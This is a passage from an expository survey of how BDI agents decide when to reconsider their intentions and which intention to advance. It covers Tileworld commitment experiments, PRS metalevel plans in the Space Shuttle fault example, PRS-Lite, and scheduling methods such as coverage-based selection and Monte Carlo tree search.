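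Leask also argues that an agent should sometimes abandon a task that is still possible and still wanted, even after making progress on it, because a conflicting task is preferable. None of Rao and Georgeff's strategies requires this. A rover that receives an urgent alarm partway through a collection round also needs something like the filter override.

The definitions also leave open how the agent comes to believe that something is impossible. A single-minded Milou would keep trying the closed door until it concluded that the door would not open, which could take a second or an hour depending on the programmer's rules for updating its beliefs. The definitions don't specify how often the agent should check its intentions either. Checking every intention in every cycle makes the agent responsive but uses time it could spend acting.

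### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers have measured this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. Cariani reports that Pollack and Ringuette's override made the agent stop to consider a new hole when it was worth more than the current target by at least a set margin. With a 3-point margin, an agent on its way to a 7-point hole would ignore a 9-point hole but consider an 11-point one.

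David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the grid by removing the tiles, so that the agent scored just by reaching a hole. The agent always knew where the holes were without having to search for them. They measured its effectiveness by dividing its score by the highest score it could have achieved. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned after four steps, and a bold one that completed its whole plan before making another. They also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

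The bold agent, which never changes its mind, did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time replanning, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast. "Bold" is the established term, but Cariani dislikes it and prefers "stubborn".

In these comparisons the agents replanned on a fixed schedule. Kinny and Georgeff then tested three rules for replanning in response to changes: when the agent's target hole vanished, when it vanished or a nearer hole appeared, and when it vanished or any new hole appeared. A bold agent that replanned when its target vanished beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change.

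For example, suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The table shows when each agent would reach the hole, and when it would start making a new plan if the hole vanished just after time 8.

| When the agent replans | Reaches the hole | Starts a new plan if the hole vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 36 | 9 |
| After four steps | 18 | 12 |
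| At the end of the plan | 14 | 14 |
| At the end of the plan, or when the target vanishes | 14 | 9 |

A cautious agent has an advantage in a fast-changing world because it soon stops pursuing holes that have disappeared. An agent that replans only when its target disappears stops just as soon, without having to make a new plan after every step. It still misses some opportunities, because a better hole may appear nearby while its old target remains. The other two rules deal with this, though an agent that replans for every new hole will often spend time only to conclude that it should carry on as before.

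The result supports event-driven reconsideration over a fixed timetable, but the experiment made events very easy to handle. The agent learned immediately and without effort that its target had gone, whereas a real agent may notice such an event late. Kinny and Georgeff also knew in advance which events mattered. Effectiveness is an overall score across many holes, so one very serious mistake, such as ignoring a fire alarm during a month of otherwise excellent cleaning, would barely lower it.

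### Comparing the gain with the cost

In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the designer decided beforehand how committed the agent would be. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to decide this itself while running, since its designer may not know what conditions it will face. They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

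At any moment, the agent can carry out the next step of its current plan or it can deliberate. Deliberation is useful only if it replaces that next step with a better one. Its estimated value is

*V* = *B* − *C*,

where *B* is the expected improvement from changing what the agent does next and *C* is the cost of the time spent deliberating. The agent reconsiders if *V* is positive and otherwise acts.

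For example, suppose deliberating loses the agent 2 points, and changing its plan would gain it 15. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will change its plan, the expected gain is 1.5 points, which is less than the loss, so it should carry on. At 20 per cent, the expected gain is 3 points and it should reconsider. The break-even chance is 2 divided by 15, or about 13 per cent. If changing the plan would gain 200 points, because the event might be a fire, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. So an agent using this rule can ignore most events and still stop for an unlikely emergency.

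To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate the gain without first deliberating. Schut and Wooldridge tried this in a version of Tileworld that has holes but no tiles. Their agent roughly estimates how near a better hole might be by dividing its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its intended hole is nearer than this estimate, the agent keeps going.

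Suppose an agent is 4 steps from its hole and an average of 10 steps from the squares on the grid. If it expects that two new holes have appeared, it estimates that the nearest is 5 steps away, so it keeps going. If it expects three, the estimate falls to about 3.3 steps, so it deliberates.

Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent against a bold one and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, in 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and then the cautious agent did better. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change.

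The advantage shrank once planning took time. The adaptive agent's effectiveness then came very close to the bold agent's, while the cautious agent fell furthest behind when planning took longest. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent superior because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. Making fewer moves matters for a robot running on a battery, but the adaptive agent had a clear advantage in score only when planning took no time.

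The adaptive agent also replanned earlier in its plans as planning became slower, which the general model does not seem to recommend. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during slow planning, so the resulting plans go out of date sooner. However, their Tileworld rule has no term for the cost of planning, and slower planning only increases the number of new holes the agent expects. In the earlier example, raising the cost of deliberation from 2 to 4 would raise the break-even chance from 13 to 27 per cent, so an agent should be less willing to reconsider unless the likely gain had also grown. The experiment therefore tests a rough substitute for weighing gain against cost.

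This rule is also difficult to use for interruptions. The researchers told the agent how quickly holes appear and disappear, but not when or where a particular hole appeared, so it reconsidered when enough time had passed for something to have probably changed. This is useful for deciding how often to look around, but an agent with an alarm ringing needs to judge that particular alarm.

Milou comes closer to doing this. Parsons and colleagues combined a BDI program, which chose where Milou should go, with a navigation system that worked out how to get there. Ten times a second, the navigation system recalculated the adequacy of its current route, from 0 to 1. The figure took account of how easy the route was, whether the conditions for using it still held, and whether the robot's steering behaviours conflicted. The BDI program ran every two seconds and could reconsider its intentions if adequacy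 fell or the robot had made progress towards its current goal.

In a simulated run, Milou set off for room A. After about 20 seconds its sonar detected that the door was closed, and the adequacy of its route dropped to 0. The navigation system found another way in, through a long corridor cluttered with boxes, but this route scored only 0.2. The BDI program reconsidered, and at about 30 seconds it sent Milou to room B, leaving room A for later.

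A true-or-false belief would have been less useful, because room A was still reachable. The low score signalled to the BDI program that the task had become difficult enough to justify comparing alternatives. Parsons and colleagues present this single simulated run as an illustration, and it cannot establish how often such scores would trigger unnecessary reconsideration. A measure of the current route also misses events elsewhere. If a fire broke out in the laboratory while Milou was approaching an open door to room A, the adequacy of its route would not change.

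### Is reconsideration reasoning about reasoning?

Schut and Wooldridge call their method metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Van Zee and Icard took the same approach and developed several metareasoning strategies for a Tileworld agent. Cariani objected in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 that the description adds little to our understanding of what such agents do.

Cariani criticises a later paper by Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons that uses the same Tileworld rule. The rule compares the distance to one hole with a figure calculated from the grid's size and the number of new holes. Cariani sees this as a basic test of the agent's surroundings, and doubts that the two figures are good estimates of the value of acting and the value of deliberating. For example, they ignore how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. If the agent were trying to reach 100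 points as soon as possible, different facts would matter.

One could use the word "metareasoning" more loosely, for anything that controls when an agent thinks. Cariani accepts that the Tileworld rule would then qualify, but so would every other way of deciding whether to reconsider. Calling a rule metareasoning would then imply nothing about how the agent should decide, and would give no reason to expect it to compare expected values.

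Bratman's account of human intentions gives the objection some support. He emphasises that people often leave an intention alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. He thinks we should look mainly at the consequences of the habit itself. A person who routinely ignores minor changes of plan may be acting rationally even on a day when reconsidering would have led to a better result, provided the habit is a good one.

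*The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) adopts Russell's definition of metareasoning as any computation concerned with running other computations in the same agent. Under this definition, even a crude comparison of distances counts as metareasoning if it determines whether the agent deliberates.

This is the loose sense that Cariani finds uninformative, but the theory behind it does provide a standard for judging the test. A good test tends to fire when the agent can expect to gain more from deliberating than it loses by doing so. The designer can do that calculation in advance and give the agent only a simple threshold, such as the 13 per cent in the earlier example. Cariani seems right that the running agent need not reason about its own reasoning, but the designer still needs some such calculation to choose between simple tests.

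Cariani proposes that the agent compare options on individual features it can assess with almost no effort, such as a hole's points or its distance. The override fires if a conflicting option is better than the current intention on any one feature by more than the threshold set for that feature. If an agent is heading for a 5-point hole and a 7-point hole appears, the difference is 2, so a threshold of 1 would make it reconsider and a threshold of 3 would not. Cariani does not specify how to set the thresholds, but an obvious way is to weigh the expected gain against the effort of deliberation.

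The proposal takes little computation and is more general than a rule about holes, although Cariani offers a worked example and no simulation results. Applying it to alarms requires care because, in his formal version, the override compares a new option only with an existing intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent has no such intention, the option stays filtered out. Repairing a jet does not answer the question of which tool to fetch, so the repair might never trigger Flakey's override. A designer could avoid this by using a broader question, such as "What should the robot do next?", and including danger to the crew among the features the override compares.

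## Writing explicit rules for what goes first

Once an agent has decided to rethink its work, it needs a way to choose which task goes first. In AgentSpeak, the programmer writes the rules for this choice into the selection functions, which stay the same while the agent runs. The designers of PRS wanted to build as few choices as possible into the interpreter, so they left most to metalevel plans, which act on the agent's own goals and intentions.

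A simpler approach would be to give every plan a number and run the highest first. Georgeff and Lansky (1985), in *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*, rejected this because a plan's importance often depends on the circumstances and is hard to express as a number. They also wanted the agent to compare whole procedures. In their example, doctors can diagnose a disease by running a series of expensive tests or by operating. Each step leading up to the operation may be cheaper than any of the tests, so a program that compared single steps would make the incision before discovering the full cost of operating.

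### How PRS chooses a plan

The PRS interpreter adds at most one plan to the agent's intentions at a time. If the plan responds to a new event, the interpreter puts it at the front, where it runs immediately. With only ordinary plans, the agent could never take on two tasks and leave one until later. But the interpreter can also add a metalevel plan, which can then add several intentions and put them in order.

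The difficulty is that the interpreter finds out how many plans are applicable only partway through its cycle. Ingrand and Georgeff dealt with this by turning the list of applicable plans into a belief, which can trigger a metalevel plan just as a warning light can trigger an ordinary one. The loop runs as follows:

1. Find the plans that the latest beliefs and goals make applicable.
2. Post the list of these plans as a belief, called `soak` (for "set of applicable knowledge areas").
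3. See whether this belief makes any metalevel plans applicable. If it does, post a new list containing only those plans.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more plans become applicable.
5. Pick a plan at random from the last list that contained any, and add it to the intentions.
6. Execute one step of an intention and begin again.

If the first list is empty, the interpreter simply carries on with the existing intentions.

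The shuttle application had a metalevel plan, here called the selector, that became applicable whenever the list contained more than one plan. The table shows how the loop reaches the selector when the agent could either check a suspect sensor or report a pressure.

| Pass | Applicable plans | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the sensor, report the pressure | The list has two plans, so the selector becomes applicable |
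| 2 | The selector | The list has one plan, so nothing else becomes applicable |
| 3 | None | The interpreter goes back to the list from pass 2 and picks the selector |

The random choice is harmless here because the list has only one member. The selector then runs and orders the two ordinary plans. Without the selector, the interpreter would have chosen between checking and reporting at random.

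Sometimes several metalevel plans are applicable at once. Ingrand and Georgeff considered picking one at random or giving them fixed priorities, but decided to let further metalevel plans choose between them through the same loop. This is flexible, but it can create an endless loop if the plans apply too broadly. Suppose an agent had two selectors, each applicable to any list of more than one plan. A list of two ordinary plans would make both selectors applicable. The next list would contain both selectors, which would make them applicable again, and the simplified loop that Ingrand and Georgeff published would never end. Restricting one selector to lists of ordinary plans would prevent this.

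An endless loop at this stage would be serious because the published interpreter collects outside events only after the loop has finished. Once a metalevel plan has joined the intentions, however, the interpreter checks for events after each step, so an alarm can trigger another metalevel plan that postpones a long decision or cuts it short. Ingrand and Georgeff contrast this with the "blackboard" systems of the time, in which tasks shared a store of data. Those systems ran their scheduler for every waiting task in every cycle, and an event could not interrupt an action that had already begun.

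Metalevel plans can also respond to other changes inside the agent. For example, a failed goal might trigger a metalevel plan for deciding whether to try again. The designer can make the agent more cautious by writing triggers that call these plans often, or bolder by writing triggers that call them rarely.

When no metalevel plan applies, PRS falls back on fixed rules. Georgeff and Ingrand describe one for a task waiting for some condition. As soon as the condition becomes true, the interpreter suspends whatever else is running and starts that task. This is sensible if the task is urgent, but a routine task would also interrupt more important work unless the programmer had written a metalevel plan to prevent it.

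### The shuttle's stuck sensor

The shuttle application handled faults in the Reaction Control System, which has one module at the front of the shuttle and two at the back. Each module stores helium at about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and regulators reduce the pressure to about 245 psi to push fuel and oxidiser towards the jets. On a normal mission, at least four controllers watched the system continuously.

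Georgeff and Ingrand divided the work between two PRS agents. The first ran the malfunction procedures, much as they appear in the shuttle's manuals. It worked only with pressures and valve positions, and had no information about individual sensors or switches. The second agent worked out the pressures from the sensor readings and looked for faulty equipment. When it received a request to move a valve, it asked an astronaut to set a switch, then waited for an indicator to confirm that the valve had moved.

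This kept the malfunction procedures easy to read, but it made the first agent depend on the second for every pressure reading. When a pressure sensor jammed, for example, the second agent had to answer the first agent's request for the tank's pressure and also find out why one sensor read 170 psi and the other 245. If it answered the request first, it would report the average, about 207, which would make the false alarm look more credible.

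Georgeff and Ingrand avoided this by marking certain plans as "safety handlers", which should run as early as possible. The selector puts all safety handlers ahead of other intentions. The plan for investigating the sensors was a safety handler and the plan for reporting a pressure was not, so the agent identified the jammed sensor before it reported 245.

The order has to hold for the whole check. The plan for investigating the sensors begins by waiting a few seconds. If the agent put the check first only when the check had a step ready, it would answer the request during the wait and still report 207. In PRS, the agent must finish or drop an intention before it can run any that come later in the order, so the request waits even while the check is idle. Georgeff and Ingrand report that the agent also put off a request that arrived after a check had begun.

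PRS got the order right only because its designers knew that readings from a suspect sensor are unreliable and labelled the check as urgent. The label leaves out their reason for running the check first, which was that the answer depended on the sensors. Applied literally, the selector's rule would therefore also delay a request about a different tank, even if that tank's sensors were working perfectly.

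In *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, Georgeff and Ingrand call this scheme "quite a weak form of planning". They expected that metalevel plans that accounted for time, costs and benefits would make the agent more reliable. They were also struck by how little planning the agent needed when it had a large stock of good procedures.

### When labels compete or are missing

The selector puts safety handlers ahead of everything else, but the label does not rank them against each other, so the designer needs another rule for when two compete. Such conflicts are likely, because safety can require several things at once. Georgeff and Lansky explain that the shuttle's procedures make the equipment safe before diagnosing the fault, but often have to do so in an order that preserves evidence of what went wrong.

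Ranking whole plans may not be enough. To isolate a leak, for example, PRS has the astronauts close all the valves in the leaking system, and then looks for the section where the pressure is still falling. Suppose a single agent had to do this while one of its pressure sensors was suspect. It could close the valves without a reliable reading but would need one to find the leak, so the best order is to close the valves, check the sensor and then look for the leaking section. The programmer cannot produce this order by labelling the whole procedure as a safety handler or giving it a high priority number. They would have to split the procedure in two or write a metalevel plan specifically for a leak combined with a suspect sensor.

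A missing label may be harder to discover. Suppose a programmer adds a plan for checking a new type of sensor and forgets to mark it as a safety handler. The selector will treat it as an ordinary plan, and the agent may report a pressure before running the check. No error message appears, and the agent may often choose the right order by chance, so a few tests could easily miss the mistake. Labelling every plan that might matter wouldn't solve the problem, because the label is useful only if most plans don't have it.

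Some conflicts over order need no rule. Each step of a PRS plan describes a condition to bring about, such as a valve being closed. If two plans need the same valve closed, whichever runs second can skip that step because the valve is already closed. Georgeff and Lansky report that a shuttle flight had to abort because the onboard system lacked this ability. All its procedures for closing a manifold (a section of pipework) assumed that the manifold was open, so the system could not proceed when the manifold was already closed.

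Rules about order also don't help when the agent has no suitable plan. Georgeff and Lansky estimated that in about 10 to 20 per cent of cases, none of the shuttle's malfunction procedures was appropriate. Mission controllers, engineers and astronauts then had to devise a test from first principles, which Georgeff and Lansky considered beyond any automatic system of the time.

The shuttle project could not establish how often the labels would fail in practice. Georgeff and Ingrand tested the two agents on their own simulator, which could imitate jammed sensors, stuck valves, leaks and failed regulators. They regarded this as a severe test and were pleased with the results, but wrote that several "critical research problems" had to be solved before PRS would be reliable enough for actual space operations. They planned to add the remaining procedures and flight rules for the jets and to test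 the agents on the main shuttle simulators at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

Ingrand and Georgeff add that they had not investigated how other metalevel plans or default rules would have affected the agents. The tests therefore support the claim that a simple label can produce the right order for faults the designers had anticipated. They provide little evidence about unexpected combinations of faults or whether a different scheme would have done better.

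### PRS-Lite

Metalevel plans take time, even if an alarm can interrupt them. Myers's *A Procedural Knowledge Approach to Task-level Control* describes PRS-Lite, a smaller relative of PRS that ran on SRI's robot Flakey. Flakey had to complete a cycle of sensing, interpreting and acting every 100 milliseconds, so Myers left out metalevel reasoning to save time. PRS-Lite had fewer than 500 lines of code. It usually had 10 to 15 intentions active, and together with the robot's low-level behaviours it used roughly 5 to 30 milliseconds of each cycle.

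In PRS-Lite, each plan names the plans that it starts or stops, and the system does not compile a list of applicable plans and choose between them. An `Intend` step starts another plan, an `Unintend` step ends one, and a `Wait-for` step pauses the current plan until some condition is true. In one of Myers's examples, a navigation plan works out a route and starts two further plans. One follows the route, and the other waits for a signal that something has gone wrong. If the signal comes, the second plan ends the first, and the navigation plan works out a new route.

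The programmer can also give intentions priorities, but these only determine the order in which PRS-Lite processes intentions within a cycle. Every cycle, it processes the current step of each active intention, so a low-priority task still advances while a high-priority one is running. To make one task wait for another to finish, the programmer has to write that order into the plans.

In the shuttle example, the plan for reporting a pressure would need a `Wait-for` step that lasted until the sensor check was over. Every other plan that used those sensors would need one too, and if the programmer forgot one, the agent could report 207 again. But only those plans would have to wait. The agent could still handle requests about other tanks, which the safety-handler rule would not allow.

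Myers acknowledges that this approach makes the designer responsible for providing adequate plans, but argues that Flakey's work didn't require metalevel reasoning. Flakey's programmers wrote more than 50 substantial plans, for tasks such as following people, exploring and making deliveries. In one of the most complicated tasks, the robot had to collect an object from someone, asking where they had gone if they weren't in their usual place, and deliver it to someone else. These tasks show that a robot can do useful work without metalevel plans. However, PRS-Lite could not suspend an intention at an arbitrary point, so an urgent event on the way to a delivery could force Flakey to abandon its route and plan it again afterwards.

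The size of the plan library probably matters. In *UM-PRS*, Lee, Huber and colleagues describe a version of PRS for controlling military robot vehicles that also began without metalevel control. They intended to add it as the library grew, because more plans would then apply in the same situation. With only a few plans, a programmer can foresee most conflicts and deal with them directly. This is much harder when a library contains hundreds of plans by different people.

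### Priorities as beliefs

A safety-handler label and a `Wait-for` step stay the same while the agent runs. Ismail and Shapiro, in *Conscious Error Recovery and Interrupt Handling*, argue that priorities should be able to change with the situation. For example, suppose a robot is carrying a block to a table when its battery runs low. It should put the block down before recharging if it has already reached the table, but recharge first if it is at the recharging station.

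Their agent therefore keeps its priorities as beliefs, each of which ranks one act above another at a particular time. It can infer these beliefs from general rules, and a person can add new ones in ordinary English while the agent is working. When it perceives something that calls for action, it considers the new acts together with those already under way, and then does the following:

1. It stops any current act that has a lower priority than another act in the group.
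2. It starts the acts with the highest priority, unless they are already under way.
3. When these have achieved their goals, it repeats the procedure with the remaining acts, including any that it stopped.

A sequence of acts has the priority of whichever act comes next. Suppose the robot has just picked up the block when it notices that its battery is low. The next act is going to the table, and if recharging has a higher priority than that, the robot recharges and then continues to the table. If it notices the low battery only when it reaches the table, the next act is putting the block down, which has a higher priority than recharging, so the robot does that first.

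The same method could deal with the leak. The programmer would rank closing the valves above checking the sensor, and checking the sensor above looking for the leaking section. Once the valves were closed, the agent would interrupt the leak procedure to check the sensor, so nobody would need to split the procedure in two.

This flexibility requires Ismail and Shapiro's agent to deduce its priorities before it acts, whereas PRS matches plans to events without deduction. They give no limit on how long this deduction might take. They also report no experiments, so the case for their design rests on its definitions and examples.

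If the agent has no belief about which of two acts is more important, it treats them as equal and starts both in an arbitrary order, possibly running them at the same time. For example, a robot with no ranking between going to the table and going to the recharging station could start driving to both. Ismail and Shapiro warn that the agent needs a ranking for any acts that use the same equipment, such as its wheels or cameras.

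Contradictory priorities could bring the robot to a standstill. Suppose one operator tells it that recharging is more important than going to the table, and another tells it the opposite. Under Ismail and Shapiro's definitions, neither act would have the highest priority. The robot would stop whichever was under way, start neither, and repeat the procedure with the same two acts. Ismail and Shapiro assume that priorities never form such a circle, but an agent that accepts instructions from several people would have to check each new priority against those it already has.

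## Scheduling goals by priority, deadline and look-ahead

Metalevel plans, `Wait-for` steps and ranked acts all require someone to foresee which tasks will compete, so researchers have looked for intention selection methods that work for any set of plans. The simplest use no information about the plans. Others take account of what each plan needs and changes, how easily it could become unusable, or when it must finish.

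### Taking tasks in turn

First-in-first-out selection runs the oldest intention until it succeeds or can't continue, then starts the next. Round-robin selection runs a fixed number of steps of each intention in turn. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) notes that Jason uses round-robin by default, while another agent platform, JACK, lets the developer choose between the two.

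Round-robin selection lets one plan undo what another has just prepared. One of Yao and Logan's test cases is a BDI agent that controls a lift. Suppose Ann is waiting on floor 2 and Bob on floor 7. For each of them, the agent has a plan that first brings the lift to their floor and then lets them board.

| Step | Intention | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's | Move to floor 2 | The lift is at floor 2 |
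| 2 | Bob's | Move to floor 7 | The lift is at floor 7 |
| 3 | Ann's | Let Ann board | Fails, because the lift has left floor 2 |

An agent using first-in-first-out selection avoids this by delivering Ann before it starts on Bob. But this method fails in another of Yao and Logan's examples, in which a Mars rover has to examine a rock and send an image to Earth. To examine the rock, the rover collects a sample, which it can do only while in position, and then analyses the sample, which overwrites its data buffer. To send the image, it compresses the picture in the buffer and then transmits it, which requires turning out of position.

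The rover has to compress the image before analysing the sample, because the analysis overwrites the image. It also has to collect the sample before transmitting the image, because it is no longer in position to collect after transmitting. Finishing either task before starting the other therefore fails. Four of the six possible orders meet both constraints, and round-robin selection happens to produce one of them: collect, compress, analyse, transmit.

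Whether either rule works therefore depends on the plans. Both rules also treat an alarm like any other task. Under first-in-first-out selection, the alarm waits for every older task to finish. If the agent instead runs one step of each intention in turn and has nine other intentions, a five-step emergency procedure can take 50 steps.

### Finding conflicts in advance

An agent can avoid some of these failures if it has information about the conditions its plans need and the effects they have. John Thangarajah and colleagues proposed a way to summarise this information before the agent runs, and Yao and Logan later tested it against their own method. Thangarajah's method represents each task as a tree, in which a goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into its subgoals. Working up the tree, the method collects the conditions and effects for each goal. An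 effect is definite if every plan for the goal has it, and possible if only some do. The agent updates these summaries as it runs.

When the agent is about to adopt a new goal, it compares the goal's effects with the conditions that its current tasks still rely on. It then classes the goal as definitely safe, definitely in conflict or possibly in conflict. If the agent can't pursue the goal safely, it delays the new intention until the current task no longer needs the condition. For example, once the lift has reached floor 2, Ann's plan relies on the lift staying there until she boards. Moving to floor 7 would definitely break that condition, so the agent delays Bob's intention.

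This method cannot solve the rover's problem because it treats each plan as a unit. Whichever plan the rover runs first ruins the other, so the only solution is to switch between them partway through. The method also delays urgent tasks that would disrupt routine ones. If a fire procedure required the lift to go to the ground floor, the agent would delay the procedure until Ann had boarded. A designer would have to exempt emergencies from the delay.

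Waiting does not help when two plans can never both succeed. Khan and Lespérance (2011), in *SR-APL*, give the example of an agent that has to build two towers. Its plan for each tower puts together a green block and a blue block. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but the agent has only one block of each colour.

### Revising a set of intentions

An agent in this position has to drop a task or find another way of doing it. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) defines which revised sets of intentions are acceptable. It ranks them first by how wide a range of circumstances they would succeed in, then by how many top-level goals they keep, and then by how little they change the agent's chosen plans.

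In one example, an agent has $1,700 and intends to buy a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost between $300 and $500. If the agent could only drop intentions, it would have to give up one of the purchases. But its plan library also contains a plan to buy a Lenovo laptop for at most $1,000. Even with a $500 printer, the total would be at most $1,500, so the agent can switch laptops and buy both.

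With only $1,400, the Lenovo and the printer might cost too much. The agent would then buy a laptop on the web for at most $800, bringing the total with the printer to at most $1,300. With $1,700, it switches to the Lenovo instead, because that replaces only part of its plan for getting a laptop, while switching to the web would replace the whole plan.

Counting goals is a poor way to choose between them in an emergency. Suppose an agent can either respond to a fire or complete two errands, and is certain to succeed at whichever it chooses. Under these definitions, it would drop the goal of responding to the fire, since that leaves it with two goals instead of one. Shapiro and colleagues chose not to use costs and rewards because typical BDI languages have no way to specify them. They do not specify when an agent should revise its intentions, and they present definitions and proofs without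 an implementation.

### Running fragile tasks first

Some tasks fail because the world changes before the agent gets to them. *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection* (Waters, Padgham and Sardina, 2014) tests an earlier proposal to run the most fragile intention first, while it is still possible. An intention is fragile if it has low coverage, meaning that the agent has an applicable plan in only a small share of possible situations.

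The coverage of a plan is the share of situations in which its context holds, multiplied by the coverage of each of its subgoals. The coverage of a goal is the sum of its plans' coverages, adjusted for situations that more than one plan covers. Suppose a robot's only plan for delivering a parcel needs the door to be open, as it is in half of all situations, and contains a subgoal with a coverage of 0.75. The coverage of the delivery is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If the robot has one plan for sweeping when the lights are on and another for when they are off, the coverage of sweeping is 1. The robot should therefore deliver the parcel while the door is open and sweep afterwards.

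Counting situations this way treats an open door and a closed door as equally likely, even if the door is open for only an hour a week. Coverage also doesn't measure importance, so an emergency procedure that has a plan for every situation ranks last.

Waters and colleagues tested two versions. The steady version keeps to one intention until it finishes or gets stuck, then moves to the one with the lowest coverage. The switching version compares all the intentions again whenever a subgoal arises. Both skip an intention if its next subgoal currently has no applicable plan. The researchers also added this check to first-in-first-out and round-robin selection to find out how much it contributed.

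The tests used randomly generated agents, each with ten intentions, and varied both the coverage and how often the world changed. Each method went through at least 10,000 tests. In each task, some plans depended on a condition that an earlier plan had set up. The table gives the average percentage of intentions completed when one or three subgoals came between setting up the condition and using it.

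| Method | One subgoal | Three subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, switching | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| Coverage, steady | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| First-in-first-out with check | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| Round-robin with check | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| First-in-first-out | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Round-robin | 72.8 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the check. With one subgoal, adding the check to first-in-first-out selection raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points, and ranking tasks by coverage added only 1.2 more. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit from a small change to an existing interpreter, without calculating coverage. The ranking was more useful for fragile programs in a volatile world, where it added up to 14 points.

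The check worked even better when the agent had more to do. In a separate test in the most volatile world, first-in-first-out selection with the check completed 99 per cent of 80 intentions, 57 percentage points more than without it. With so many intentions, the agent could nearly always advance one while the others waited for conditions to improve.

These tests favour waiting, because the conditions changed at random and a blocked task was likely to become possible again. Waiting would not help an agent with a broken motor, which won't repair itself. The success rate also counts a task as a full success even if the agent finishes it very late. Waters and colleagues recognise that waiting can be dangerous when work is urgent, and say that an agent shutting down a malfunctioning nuclear reactor should look for another plan straight away. They suggest a simple priority scheme under which the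 agent never pauses urgent intentions. Alternatively, the agent could wait only until another plan became applicable higher up in the same task.

### Simulating possible orders

Yao and Logan's own method looks much further ahead than the next subgoal. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that explores a large number of possibilities by sampling some of them at random. Before choosing a step, the agent does the following:

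1. It picks a promising sequence of steps from those it has explored so far.
2. It extends the sequence with each step that some intention could take next.
3. It selects one of these extensions and completes it at random, until every goal has succeeded or no intention can continue. It does this 10 times.
4. It records the best result and uses it to guide the next round.

After 100 rounds (1,000 simulated runs), the agent takes the step that led to the most goals being achieved. To break ties, it prefers the order in which the tasks take the most similar lengths of time from adoption to completion, which Yao and Logan treat as a measure of fairness. When the world is changing quickly, it considers coverage before fairness.

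Because the search works with single steps, it can find the rover's solution. It also chooses between alternative plans for a subgoal, so the only decision left outside it is which top-level goals to adopt. However, the programmer must specify the preconditions and effects of every action.

Yao and Logan compared the methods on 50 sets of ten randomly generated tasks, all using the same 20 facts about the world. They also tested the methods on sets of ten requests for the lift. The table shows the average number of goals achieved out of ten, with a dash for methods they did not include in that test. The coverage column refers to the switching version.

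| Test | First-in-first-out | Round-robin | Summaries | Coverage | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static world, up to two plans per goal | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | – | 10 |
| Static world, mostly one plan per goal | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | – | 10 |
| About two changes per cycle | 3.28 | 1.00 | – | 8.56 | 9.08 |
| Lift, all requests at the start | 10 | 1.10 | 10 | – | 10 |

Round-robin selection did far worse in Yao and Logan's tests than in the main tests by Waters and colleagues. One reason is that Yao and Logan's tasks shared the same facts, so a step in one task could easily destroy a condition that another needed. In the earlier tests, each task had its own facts.

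Tree search also spread the delays more evenly. In the static test with up to two plans per goal, first-in-first-out selection and tree search both achieved all ten goals, but the standard deviation in completion time was roughly 43 cycles for first-in-first-out and 4 for tree search (variances of 1,856 and 19). In a fast-changing world the advantage was smaller, and tree search spread delays about as evenly as the coverage method.

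The search took 35 milliseconds to order all 150 actions of ten tasks. If nothing unexpected happens, the agent can follow that order to the end, so the search time averages about 0.2 milliseconds per cycle. But Yao and Logan's program searches again whenever the agent's beliefs or goals change, and an interruption always changes one of them. An extra 35 milliseconds matters little if each action lasts a second, but it would take up about a third of the 100-millisecond cycle that Flakey had to keep to.

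A designer would also have to change how the search scores outcomes before relying on it for alarms. Yao and Logan treat all goals as equally important, though they note that this would be easy to change. Giving an alarm more weight would make the agent more likely to deal with it eventually, but not necessarily soon, because the search counts the goals achieved and doesn't account for their urgency. Yao and Logan leave deadlines for future work.

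Later research has extended intention selection in several ways. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) deals with goals that combine reaching some state with keeping a condition true. *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. In *VEsNA-Pro*, Gatti, Casale and colleagues (2026) make video game characters behave differently from one another by letting each character's temperament, personality and emotional state influence which plans and intentions it selects. Some of these traits change as the character acts. The researchers designed two case studies with the company Untold Games.

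Researchers have made less progress in using machine learning to decide which goals an agent should commit to. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found that learned methods are becoming more popular for representing intentions and for planning, but that few researchers have used them to filter intentions. Some agent languages still lack a general method for selecting intentions. *The Intention Progression Problem* (January 2026) is a project brief on extending one of them, Gwendolen, to reason about which intention to advance. It refers to a list of difficult test problems that an international competition maintains.

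### Priorities and deadlines

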